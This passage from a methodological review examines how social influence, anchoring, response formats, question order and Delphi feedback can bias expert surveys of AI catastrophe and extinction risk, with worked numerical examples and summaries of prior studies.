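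Becker also describes an experiment he published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, in which the average itself became more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of people in a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered three times. Some were in networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of contacts, and they saw their contacts' average answer between rounds. By the third round, the spread of their answers had fallen by 43% and the typical individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. In a control condition, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and neither the mean nor the median became significantly more accurate.

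The mean improved because people with more accurate first answers tended to revise them less, so they had more influence on the group. But this advantage disappeared when one person had many more contacts than the others. The group then moved toward that person's first answer, and the error of the mean fell by 43% when this pulled the group toward the truth but rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

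Some other studies also found that accuracy improved. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 points to 10.0 and then 9.8 over three rounds. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that people's accuracy improved by similar amounts whether they saw all the other estimates or only their average.

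Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain why results differ (*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*). They concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how central a few people are and on how the first estimates are distributed, and that neither factor can be judged without the other. Both are reasons for caution about chained interviews. Everyone else may hear the first person's answer, which puts that person in a position much like that of the central person in Becker's networks, and risk estimates are highly skewed.

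### How much weight the first answer carries

Suppose 20 experts answer one after another. The first reports their own private estimate. Each later expert hears the average of the answers so far and reports a number halfway between that average and their own private estimate.

When the kth expert answers, the first expert's share of the overall average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(2k). After 20 experts it is

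(3/4) × (5/6) × (7/8) × ... × (39/40) ≈ 25%.

If nobody copied, each expert's share would be 5%. With copying, the second expert's share is about 8% and the last expert's is 2.5%. Halving the first answer's share takes about four times as many experts.

Half is probably a high estimate of how much people copy. Becker estimated that in each round, accurate participants gave a weight of about 0.74 to their own previous answer and 0.26 to what they saw, while less accurate participants copied slightly more. His estimate excludes the fewer than a fifth of cases in which people moved away from the others' average or overshot it. The next table shows how the result changes with the amount of copying in a panel of 20.

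| Weight on the average so far | First expert's share of the final average | Number of independent answers with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 |
| One quarter | 12% | 18 |
| One half | 25% | 10 |
| Three quarters | 51% | 4 |

With a copying weight of one quarter, the panel loses little precision. With a weight of one half, it loses nearly half of its effective size, and the usual formula for the standard error does not reflect the loss. If private estimates have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, as in Grace and colleagues' survey, 20 independent answers give a standard error of 5.1 points. Copying with a weight of one half raises it to 7.2, but a researcher who applied the usual formula would report about 2.7, because copying also pulls the reported answers together.

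If researchers choose the first speaker at random, copying does not bias the average, because the errors from more and less worried first speakers cancel out over many panels. A single panel's average can still be far off. If researchers instead start with a prominent expert whose private estimate is 20 points above everyone else's average, the panel's average will be about 5 points too high with half-weight copying, compared with 1 point if nobody copies.

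The median can shift even when the order is random. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median estimate for extinction was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An expert who privately estimated 5%, heard the mean and moved a quarter of the way toward it would report 7.8%. Many experts near the middle would move similarly, so the median would rise even though the expected mean stayed the same. Something similar seems to have happened in Zurich, where students' first estimates of the number of murders had a mean of 838 and a median of 170. The true figure was 198, and Lorenz and colleagues think that seeing the mean pushed students' low estimates up toward it. Nobody knows whether raising estimates of AI risk would bring them closer to the truth.

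### When the first speaker is also the seed

In a referral panel, the first speaker is usually a seed the researchers chose, so the extra weight on the first answer no longer cancels out. In the two-group model, where the true average is 8%, a six-person chain from a concerned seed averages 13.9% if everyone answers privately. If each later person instead gives half weight to the average of earlier answers, the first expert's share of the final average rises from 17% to 45%, and the expected result rises to 16.2%.

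| How the six experts answer | Expected average, concerned seed | Expected average, less concerned seed |
|---|---|---|
| Privately | 13.9% | 5.1% |
| With a quarter weight on earlier answers | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| With half weight on earlier answers | 16.2% | 3.9% |

Most of the error still comes from recruitment. With a concerned seed, referral alone adds 5.9 points of error. Half-weight copying adds another 2.4 points, and quarter-weight copying adds 1.0.

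Copying also makes the recruitment bias harder to see. Without copying, the expected answer falls to 10% by the sixth expert, and a careful researcher might notice the decline. With half-weight copying, the sixth expert's expected answer is 13.4%, so the panel appears to agree more, but its average is further from the truth.

Researchers could first collect the names of all six experts and then interview them in random order. The seed would be no more likely than anyone else to speak first, so the expected average would return to 13.9%, even if people still copied. But a random order would not reduce the recruitment bias, and the first speaker would still have 45% of the weight.

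### How earlier answers reach later experts

In a chain of interviews, experts are more likely to learn about earlier answers from the colleague who referred them or from the interviewer than from a running average, which they rarely see.

A colleague who passes on an invitation may describe the study and mention her own answers. This influence fades along the chain. If each expert gives half weight to the referrer's answer alone, the first of 20 experts accounts for 10% of the weight in the final average, twice an equal share but well below 25%. In the six-person chain from a concerned seed, the expected average is 15.3%. A well-connected expert who briefs many colleagues would have a much larger influence, like the central person in Becker's networks.

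An interviewer hears every answer, so she can carry the first expert's views into all the later interviews. She can do this without mentioning a number, for example by repeating an argument that impressed her, asking for a reply to the previous expert's objection, or looking surprised at an answer far from the others. If an expert says "maybe ten, maybe twenty", she may write down whichever figure fits what she has heard so far.

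Some of the best-known evidence that interviewers affect answers comes from *Contagious Bias in the Interview* (1929), in which Stuart Rice compared reports by interviewers who had asked destitute men in New York how they had become poor. An interviewer who supported the prohibition of alcohol named drink as the main cause in 62% of his cases, while a socialist interviewer named it in 22%. The socialist blamed economic conditions in 39% of cases, compared with 7% for the prohibitionist. The men's own explanations differed in the same direction, so the interviewers' views had probably influenced what the men said as well as what the interviewers wrote down.

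Effects are usually much smaller when interviewers read out fixed questions. In *Studies of Interviewer Variance for Attitudinal Variables* (1962), Leslie Kish measured how similar the answers given to the same interviewer were in surveys of factory workers, and found correlations from zero to about 0.07. Even a small correlation matters if one person conducts every interview. With a correlation of 0.05, 25 answers to one interviewer give about as much information as 11 independent answers. If five interviewers had spoken to five people each, the 25 answers would give about as much information as 21 independent ones.

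Interviews with AI experts differ from both studies. The interviewer often knows the subject, has a view on it and can rephrase questions freely, which gives her more influence than Kish's interviewers had. But an AI researcher who has spent years thinking about the risk may be harder to sway than a factory worker answering a question for the first time. An expert who has never estimated the probability of extinction may be easier to influence than one who has published a figure.

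Interviewers also change their questions as they learn. If the fifth expert points out that "catastrophe" is ambiguous, a good interviewer will define it for the sixth. Suppose the new definition excludes temporary disasters and lowers everyone's answer by a third. In a chain that began with concerned experts, the later answers would fall partly because of the definition and partly because the chain had reached less concerned people, and the researcher could not separate the two causes. Interviewing the experts in random order would break the link between the new definition and the kind of expert interviewed, but the average would still combine answers to two different questions.

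## How far does a number or a question order move an expert's probability?

An interviewer can shift an expert's estimate without mentioning another expert's answer, because the question itself may contain a number. "Is the risk above or below 10%?" gives the expert a figure to start from, and so does a list of percentages to choose from. Psychologists have studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number just seen, for fifty years, mostly with students answering factual questions. Researchers surveying AI experts have more often tested wording and answer format, and some of those changes moved the forecast dates by decades.

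### The standard experiment

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among participants whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65.

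Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed a measure of the effect, the anchoring index, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995):

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of about 0.5 across 15 questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. They took their anchors from the answers of a separate group who had seen no anchor, so the anchors were high or low but not absurd. High anchors had a larger effect than low ones.

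Klein, Ratliff and colleagues replicated the result in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They put four of these questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and all four effects were larger than in the original study. Publication bias cannot explain this, because the laboratories agreed on the materials in advance and reported every sample.

Anchoring is less reliable when people say what they would pay or accept for something. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the Effect of Anchoring on Valuations When the Anchor Is Transparently Uninformative*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a random price. The price had no detectable effect on their later valuations, despite a large sample. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, found a modest average effect, equivalent to a correlation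 of about 0.25. The right discount to apply to published results therefore depends on the task. Estimating the chance of extinction is probably closer to guessing the height of Everest than to pricing wine, because respondents are estimating a fact they don't know.

### Professionals, knowledge and absurd numbers

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested estate agents in Arizona for *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). The agents toured a house and read an information packet in which the asking price varied. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The anchoring index, which is the difference in valuations divided by the difference in asking prices, was 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for business students. Few agents said they had relied on the asking price.

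A number can affect an expert's judgment even when it carries no information about the case. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals throw loaded dice before they sentenced a shoplifter in a fictional case. The average sentence was about five months among those who threw a total of 3 and about eight months among those who threw a 9.

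American judges also moved toward a number they should have ignored. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave federal magistrate judges a serious injury case. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless motion claiming the damages did not reach $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion.

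If the agents' index applied to AI experts, a group asked whether the risk is above or below 20% would give a median about 6 points higher than a group asked about 5%. If the experts' private median is 5%, a shift of that size could double the reported median. The estimate would be too high if AI experts are harder to sway than agents valuing an unfamiliar house.

Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann found in *Knowledge Matters* (2013) that knowledge weakens anchoring. The knowledge that matters seems to be about the quantity being estimated, rather than general experience in the field. The agents knew far more about property than the students did, yet their anchoring index was only slightly lower. An AI researcher may likewise understand language models in detail but have no settled view on the probability of extinction. A researcher who has published an estimate of that probability, or argued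 about it for years, should be harder to move.

An absurd anchor still moves estimates, but much less than a plausible one. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after the age of 140 (*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, 1997). Their average estimates of his age at death were 50 and 67, respectively. That 17-year gap is only 13% of the gap between the anchors (an index of 0.13), but it is large for numbers that everyone could reject. Asking an AI expert whether the risk exceeds 99% could therefore still raise their estimate.

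### Why a number has this pull

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number they were given, move in the right direction and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. On this account, an expert who finds anything from 1% to 30% plausible would stop near 30% after a high anchor and near 1% after a low one, while an expert with a narrow range would give similar answers after either.

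Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead. To decide whether the risk is above or below 20%, an expert imagines that it is 20% and thinks of evidence that fits, such as a recent failure of a safety test. That evidence is still in mind when she makes her own estimate. The theory can explain why people are influenced by anchors they consciously reject, but Harris, Blower and colleagues repeatedly failed to reproduce one of the main findings supporting it (*Failures to Replicate a Key Result of the Selective Accessibility Theory of Anchoring*, 2019).

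A third possibility is that respondents assume the researcher chose the number for a reason, and so treat it as information. This would explain why an openly random price did not affect valuations of wine, but not why dice rolls affected criminal sentences. The explanation is hard to dismiss in AI surveys, because a figure in a research institute's questionnaire looks like a hint about what informed people believe. An expert who moves toward it may be behaving sensibly, but her answer is no longer a private estimate.

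*A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (Frederick and Mochon, 2012) suggests that an anchor can change how people use the response scale without changing their belief. Someone who has just estimated the weight of a small animal may say a giraffe weighs 500 pounds without imagining a smaller giraffe than they otherwise would. This matters for probabilities of extinction because few people have a firm sense of how 0.1% differs from 1%. A change of format could therefore multiply the reported number without changing how worried anyone is.

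No single explanation fits all the results, and several mechanisms may operate together. Any of them would have the same practical effect on a chain of interviews. If the interviewer starts asking "would you say more than 10%?" after the third conversation, later answers may cluster around 10% even though she never mentions what anyone else said.

### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The largest format effect in research on AI risk was found among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

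The institute then surveyed the same pool of people using a different format, which its research director describes in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Respondents saw a set of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

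Respondents now wrote a ratio instead of a percentage, saw examples, and were answering a question they had answered before, which may have suggested to them that their first answer was wrong. The design cannot separate the effects of these three changes. A follow-up suggests that the examples were at least part of the cause. When the institute removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest one still on the list. Karger said that these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

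The percentage format has the opposite weakness, because people who want to express a small risk tend to choose a small whole number, and the smallest is 1%. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. One person's improvement proves little, but it shows that a reference number doesn't always bias an estimate.

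So the lower figure isn't necessarily better. A person who gives 1 in 30 million claims to be almost certain about a technology's effects over most of a century, and the superforecasters' median was far higher, at 0.38%. AI's share of the total risk changed less between formats than the probabilities did. Based on the medians, it was two fifths in the percentage format and half in the other.

When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. It was running a larger experiment on small probabilities, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts than others. In November 2025 a member of the LEAP team wrote that the panel was testing the effects of framing and would publish the results.

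Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training may protect them from shifts as large as the public's. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence that experts hold firm views. They report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate did not materially change either specialists' or superforecasters' minds. But someone can resist an argument and still give a different number for the same belief on a different scale. Even a small fraction of the public's shift would matter. If the AI experts in the tournament had moved a tenth as far as the public on a logarithmic scale, their median would have fallen from 3% to about 0.8%.

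### Lists of possible answers

A list of answers also suggests what a normal answer is. In *Response Scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours when most of the options were below that amount, compared with 38% when most were above it.

AI safety researchers had a similar dispute in 2021, after two surveys of people working on long-term risks from AI gave different results. In one, the 44 respondents could write any probability. Their median was 30% for a future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The other survey gave 75 people 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%, for the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10%, although the question also covered deliberate misuse and so should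 have produced a higher figure.

The open-ended survey's organiser pointed out that 14 of the 33 options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which might have made low answers seem normal. He doubted that listing the low options first had made much difference.

Recruitment explains part of the gap. MIRI staff made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer in the open-ended survey, compared with 2% in the other survey. Their average answer in the open-ended survey was 80%. Without them and the people who named no employer, that survey's mean falls from 40% to 28%, close to the other survey's 23%, but its median falls only to 26%, still well above 10%. The list and the difference in wording may each account for some of the remaining gap, and neither survey assigned people to a format at random.

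The ranges offered at the Harvard event may have had a similar effect, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists them among several possible reasons for the audience's high answers.

Fixed options caused a different problem in LEAP. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answers, such as 23% for rapid progress, as probabilities. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" could reasonably answer either 51% or 100%. The institute corrected the wording of its report. The critics also thought the slow scenario was so ambitious that a sceptic had no suitable option. A member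 of the team replied that respondents only needed to pick the closest match.

### The AI Impacts wording experiments

AI Impacts' surveys provide better evidence, because the organisers assigned researchers to different versions of a question at random. These are the main comparisons from 2023:

| What differed | Results |
|---|---|
| Respondents supplied years or probabilities | 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (supplying years) or 34 years (supplying probabilities) |
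| All tasks or all occupations | 50% chance by 2047 (tasks) or 2116 (occupations) |
| Cause or deadline in the extinction question | Share giving at least 10%: 47% (any AI cause), 51% (loss of control), 41% (any AI cause, within 100 years) |
| One more example of AI safety research | No significant effect on how much priority respondents gave it |

The combined forecast moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, less than the 17-year gap in the first row. Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. Every survey used both versions, so the trend over time is more trustworthy than any single date.

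Anchoring may contribute to the gap, since one version of the question shows respondents years and the other shows them percentages. The way the dates are calculated may also contribute. If a respondent gives HLMI a 40% chance within 40 years, the longest period in the question, the later date at which the chance reaches 50% has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

The effect does not appear in every AI survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found that the median forecasts did not differ significantly between the formats.

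The researchers' raw answers suggest that the two formats still produced differently shaped curves. Those who gave probabilities had medians of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Those who gave years had medians of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. A straight line between the first two points gives about 18% for 2034. Giving years therefore seems to have made the event look less likely in the near term but more likely by the end of the century. Respondents who gave years could not answer "never", which probably raised the later figures.

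Outside AI, von Winterfeldt compared the two formats as a way of reducing overconfidence. Methods meant to widen people's ranges, including fixing the values and asking for probabilities, had only a small positive effect. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a more sensitive test, in which 1,147 people answered some of the same questions in both formats several surveys apart. Comparing each person's answers with their own in this way would suit studies of AI experts, because there are few of them.

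Answers to the extinction questions differed less than their medians suggest. Extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from any AI cause, because the second includes the first. Yet the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for any cause. One median was twice the other because the shares of respondents giving at least 10% were 51% and 47%, just above and just below half. With 661 and 1,321 respondents, that four-point difference could easily be chance. The share was lower for extinction within 100 years, which makes sense because the deadline excludes later extinctions.

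Comparing these answers with those on HLMI's long-run impact gives stronger evidence of a format effect. The long-run question asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question about extinction from any AI cause. If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, because that question assumed that HLMI would exist and covered other extremely bad outcomes. A likely explanation is that people lean toward giving every listed outcome an equal share, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). An equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with two. The median was 5% in both formats, so the difference came mainly from people with high estimates.

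### The order of the questions

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is the closest these surveys come to measuring the effect of question order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, so full automation of occupations should not come much later. But before respondents answered about all occupations, they had to estimate when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when machines could do it.

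Thinking about the job that is hardest to automate could well lead respondents to give a later date for the automation of all occupations. However, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some may not regard an occupation as a set of tasks. Random assignment shows that the combined differences between the questions changed the answers, but not how much of the change came from the order. To find out, researchers would have to ask some respondents about all occupations first.

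Other order effects might matter too, but that is an inference from research on different subjects. One such effect depends on whether a general question comes before or after a specific one. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (1991), Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and with their marriages. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first, apparently because people then had their marriages in mind. When an introduction told respondents that both questions were coming, starting with marriage, the correlation fell to 0.18. They seem to have taken the life question to mean the rest of their lives, apart from marriage.

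In an AI survey, question order could bias estimates in either direction. An expert who has just estimated the risk of AI-designed pathogens may give that danger too much weight in her overall estimate, or leave it out if she thinks the interviewer now wants to hear about the other risks.

Asking an expert about separate scenarios before asking for the total risk will probably raise the total. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about causes of death. One group put the share of deaths due to natural causes at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. An expert might say 5% for extinction from AI if asked directly, but 3% for misuse, 3% for loss of control and 2% for war between states using AI. If she writes down those three figures first, which sum to 8%, she is unlikely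 to give a total of 5%.

Even specialists may give too little probability to causes that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed whole branches, people moved far too little of the probability to "all other problems", and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A list of AI scenarios that omits an important route to catastrophe could therefore lower an expert's total probability of catastrophe, even though listing scenarios usually raises it.

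The order of risk and timeline questions could matter because the risk of extinction by a given date depends partly on whether HLMI arrives by then. Suppose an expert sees a 50% chance that HLMI arrives by 2100 and a 10% chance that, if it does, it causes extinction by that date. Her estimate for extinction from HLMI by 2100 should be 5%. If the survey asks about timelines first, she is more likely to remember that HLMI may not arrive. If it asks about risk first, she may answer 10%, as though arrival were certain, and then give an earlier arrival date to keep her answers consistent. Both effects are guesses about AI experts, and their size is unknown.

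## What do interim summaries do to a panel's estimates?

In a Delphi study, researchers deliberately expose experts to influence by showing them a summary of the panel's answers and then asking them to answer again. On questions whose answers can be checked, the revised answers are usually more accurate than the first ones. But panels have also moved toward summaries that researchers made up, so greater agreement after several rounds doesn't necessarily mean the experts have learned anything.

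### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they describe asking seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 on the first questionnaire and from 167 to 360 on the fifth. Nobody could check the answers, so the exercise showed that the method can make experts' estimates converge, but not that it makes them more accurate.

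A Delphi study today usually has these steps:

1. Each participant answers the questions alone, often with written reasons. These answers are private estimates.
2. The researchers summarise the answers, for example with a median or a histogram, and remove the names from the reasons.
3. Participants read the summary and either revise their answers or keep them.
4. The researchers repeat the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing much. They report the final round's average or median.

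Saeri and colleagues give two main reasons for showing feedback. Experts can learn from one another's reasoning without knowing whose it is, which limits the influence of famous experts. Feedback can also remove disagreements that come from misreading the question. If one expert counts a large financial loss as a catastrophe and another counts only deaths, their written reasons will probably show the difference.

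### The IDEA protocol

Some studies of AI risk use a variant called the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set it out in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018):

1. Each expert investigates the question and gives a private estimate. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. For other quantities, they also say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range.
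2. The experts see one another's estimates without names and discuss them. A facilitator asks for evidence and clears up misunderstandings, but does not push for agreement.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically, often by taking a simple average.

In a conversation, experts can question an argument and get a reply, which a written summary doesn't allow. But a confident or senior speaker can sway the whole group, and people may recognise whose estimate is whose once the discussion starts.

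*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the research organisation SaferAI adopted the protocol for its risk models. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, then estimated again after a facilitated discussion of their main disagreements. Comparing the two rounds could show how far the estimates moved, but not whether they became more accurate, because nobody yet knows how much harm such attacks will cause.

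### Panels that saw false summaries

Researchers can test whether people follow a summary by giving them a false one. Cyphert and Gant did this in *The Delphi Technique* (1971), a study of what the University of Virginia's school of education should aim to do. Participants at first rated one proposed goal below average, but they rated it above average after receiving false feedback suggesting that the panel rated it highly. Cyphert and Gant concluded that a Delphi study can shape opinion as well as collect it.

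Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer also gave participants false feedback, in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* (1975), and found that answers moved toward the false figures. They argued that researchers should stop running rounds when the distribution of answers is stable, even if the panel still disagrees. Continuing until the panel agreed would keep exposing the minority to the majority's view until enough of them gave in.

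These experiments show that a summary can change answers even when there is no real evidence behind it, but not that the participants were foolish or timid. Suppose ten experts are equally good judges and make independent errors. Their best estimate is the plain average of all ten, so each should give 90% of the weight to the other nine. A sensible expert who trusted the researchers would therefore move almost all the way to the summary, even if it was false.

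An expert should move much less toward the other nine panelists' estimates if all nine formed their views from the same paper, because their answers together then provide little more evidence than one. AI experts usually can't tell from a histogram whether the other answers share a source.

Nobody appears to have given AI experts a false summary of extinction estimates, so it is unclear how far they would follow one.

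### Telling learning from conformity

When the correct answer is known, researchers can check whether revision improved the estimates. Suppose the correct answer is 10%, and five experts first answer 8, 9, 12, 15 and 36%. They then see that the mean is 16%, and some move halfway toward it.

| Who moves | Revised answers (%) | Gap between highest and lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8, 9, 12, 15, 36 | 28 points | 16.0% |
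| Everyone | 12, 12.5, 14, 15.5, 26 | 14 points | 16.0% |
| The two least accurate | 8, 9, 12, 15.5, 26 | 18 points | 14.1% |
| The three most accurate | 12, 12.5, 14, 15, 36 | 24 points | 17.9% |

Estimates converge whenever any expert revises toward the summary, but the mean improves only if the least accurate experts do most of the revising. Something like this happened in Becker's online networks, where people with better first answers revised them less. For extinction from AI, researchers can see who revised their estimates but not who was more accurate to begin with. Confidence is a poor substitute for a measure of accuracy, since a confident expert may be wrong.

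Evidence from other subjects favours the Delphi method. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that Delphi panels were more accurate in 12 studies than the average of people who answered alone, less accurate in two, and tied in two. The panels beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. But many of the experiments used students and almanac questions, and Rowe and Wright warned that such panels differ from the expert panels the method was designed for.

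Part of the improvement may come from thinking about the question a second time. Parenté, Anderson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of repetition and feedback in *An Examination of Factors Contributing to Delphi Accuracy* (1984), and concluded that asking people again mattered more than showing them the panel's answers. Researchers therefore can't attribute an improvement to feedback unless their study includes a group that answers twice without seeing feedback.

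Reasons seem to affect forecasts differently from statistics alone. In *The Impact of Task Characteristics on the Performance of Structured Group Forecasting Techniques* (1996), Rowe and Wright showed some participants the group's statistics, some its reasons, and some nothing. People who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to be improvements. Participants can simply move toward a number, but they have to find a reason persuasive before they act on it. Persuasive reasons can also be wrong, and in a debate about extinction no result will arrive in time to correct them.

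The choice of which statistic to show a panel can affect its estimates. If Grace and colleagues' respondents had seen their median for extinction and moved a quarter of the way toward it, their mean would have fallen from 16.2% to 13.4%. If they had seen the mean and moved toward that, their median would have risen. A researcher who showed one statistic and reported the other would find a shift in opinion even if nobody had heard a new argument.

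### The MIT-led study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. Both recruitment and feedback could have affected its results.

The team recruited participants in four ways. It emailed people in a database it had compiled from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals. It also asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for self-nominations, and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

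The team could track responses only for the database and the nominations, which together produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, a rate of 20%. The other 109 of the 272 experts (40%) apparently came through the form and the networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. If the 163 put a risk at 15% on average and the other 109 put it at 25%, the second group would raise the panel's average by four points, to 19%.

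Participants also chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but specialists may have chosen their subject because the risk worried them.

In the first round, in September, participants gave ratings and could add reasons. In the second and third rounds, in October and November, they saw the previous round's results and could revise their answers. The examples in the study's supplement show feedback on vulnerability ratings in both later rounds, but feedback on severity only in the third. Participants may therefore have revised their probabilities of catastrophe after feedback once instead of twice.

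The feedback consisted of histograms of the ratings, the experts' comments without names, and an AI-written summary placed above the comments. In the supplement's example, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, the summary opened with the views of experts who expected substantial to severe harm. It mentioned a prediction that AI would be able to do 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks by 2030. The view that AI has no real goals came near the end. The summary drew on 12 comments, although 125 panel members said they knew about this risk. A reader could easily have taken it for the panel's view, when it may have reflected fewer than a tenth of those 125 experts.

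Some experts read the feedback and argued with it. One was surprised that so few others saw the arts and recreation sector as highly exposed to toxic content. Another dismissed fellow panellists' explanation of where bias comes from as "hand-waving". The team chose these comments as examples to publish, so they don't show how common such resistance was.

To save participants time, the team pre-filled their earlier answers. This probably reduced the influence of the feedback, since keeping an answer took less effort than changing it. It also makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret, because the expert may have weighed the panel's arguments and rejected them or may have clicked through without considering them.

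### What the feedback could have done to the results

On average, the panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. If every expert had moved a quarter of the way from their private estimates toward the panel's average, the average would not change, but the interval would be a quarter narrower. The interval based on private estimates would then have been about 15% to 28%.

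The average could have moved in either direction. Experts with high estimates may have lowered them after seeing in the histogram that most of the panel gave lower ones. A summary that opened with severe predictions may have led others to raise theirs.

Agreement on the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough of them matched the median exactly. If 80% of first answers were that close and half of the remaining experts then moved within range, the panel would reach 90%. The final figure would correctly describe the last round, but a reader could not tell how many experts had agreed before seeing the histogram. The team did not apply this rule to the probabilities of catastrophe.

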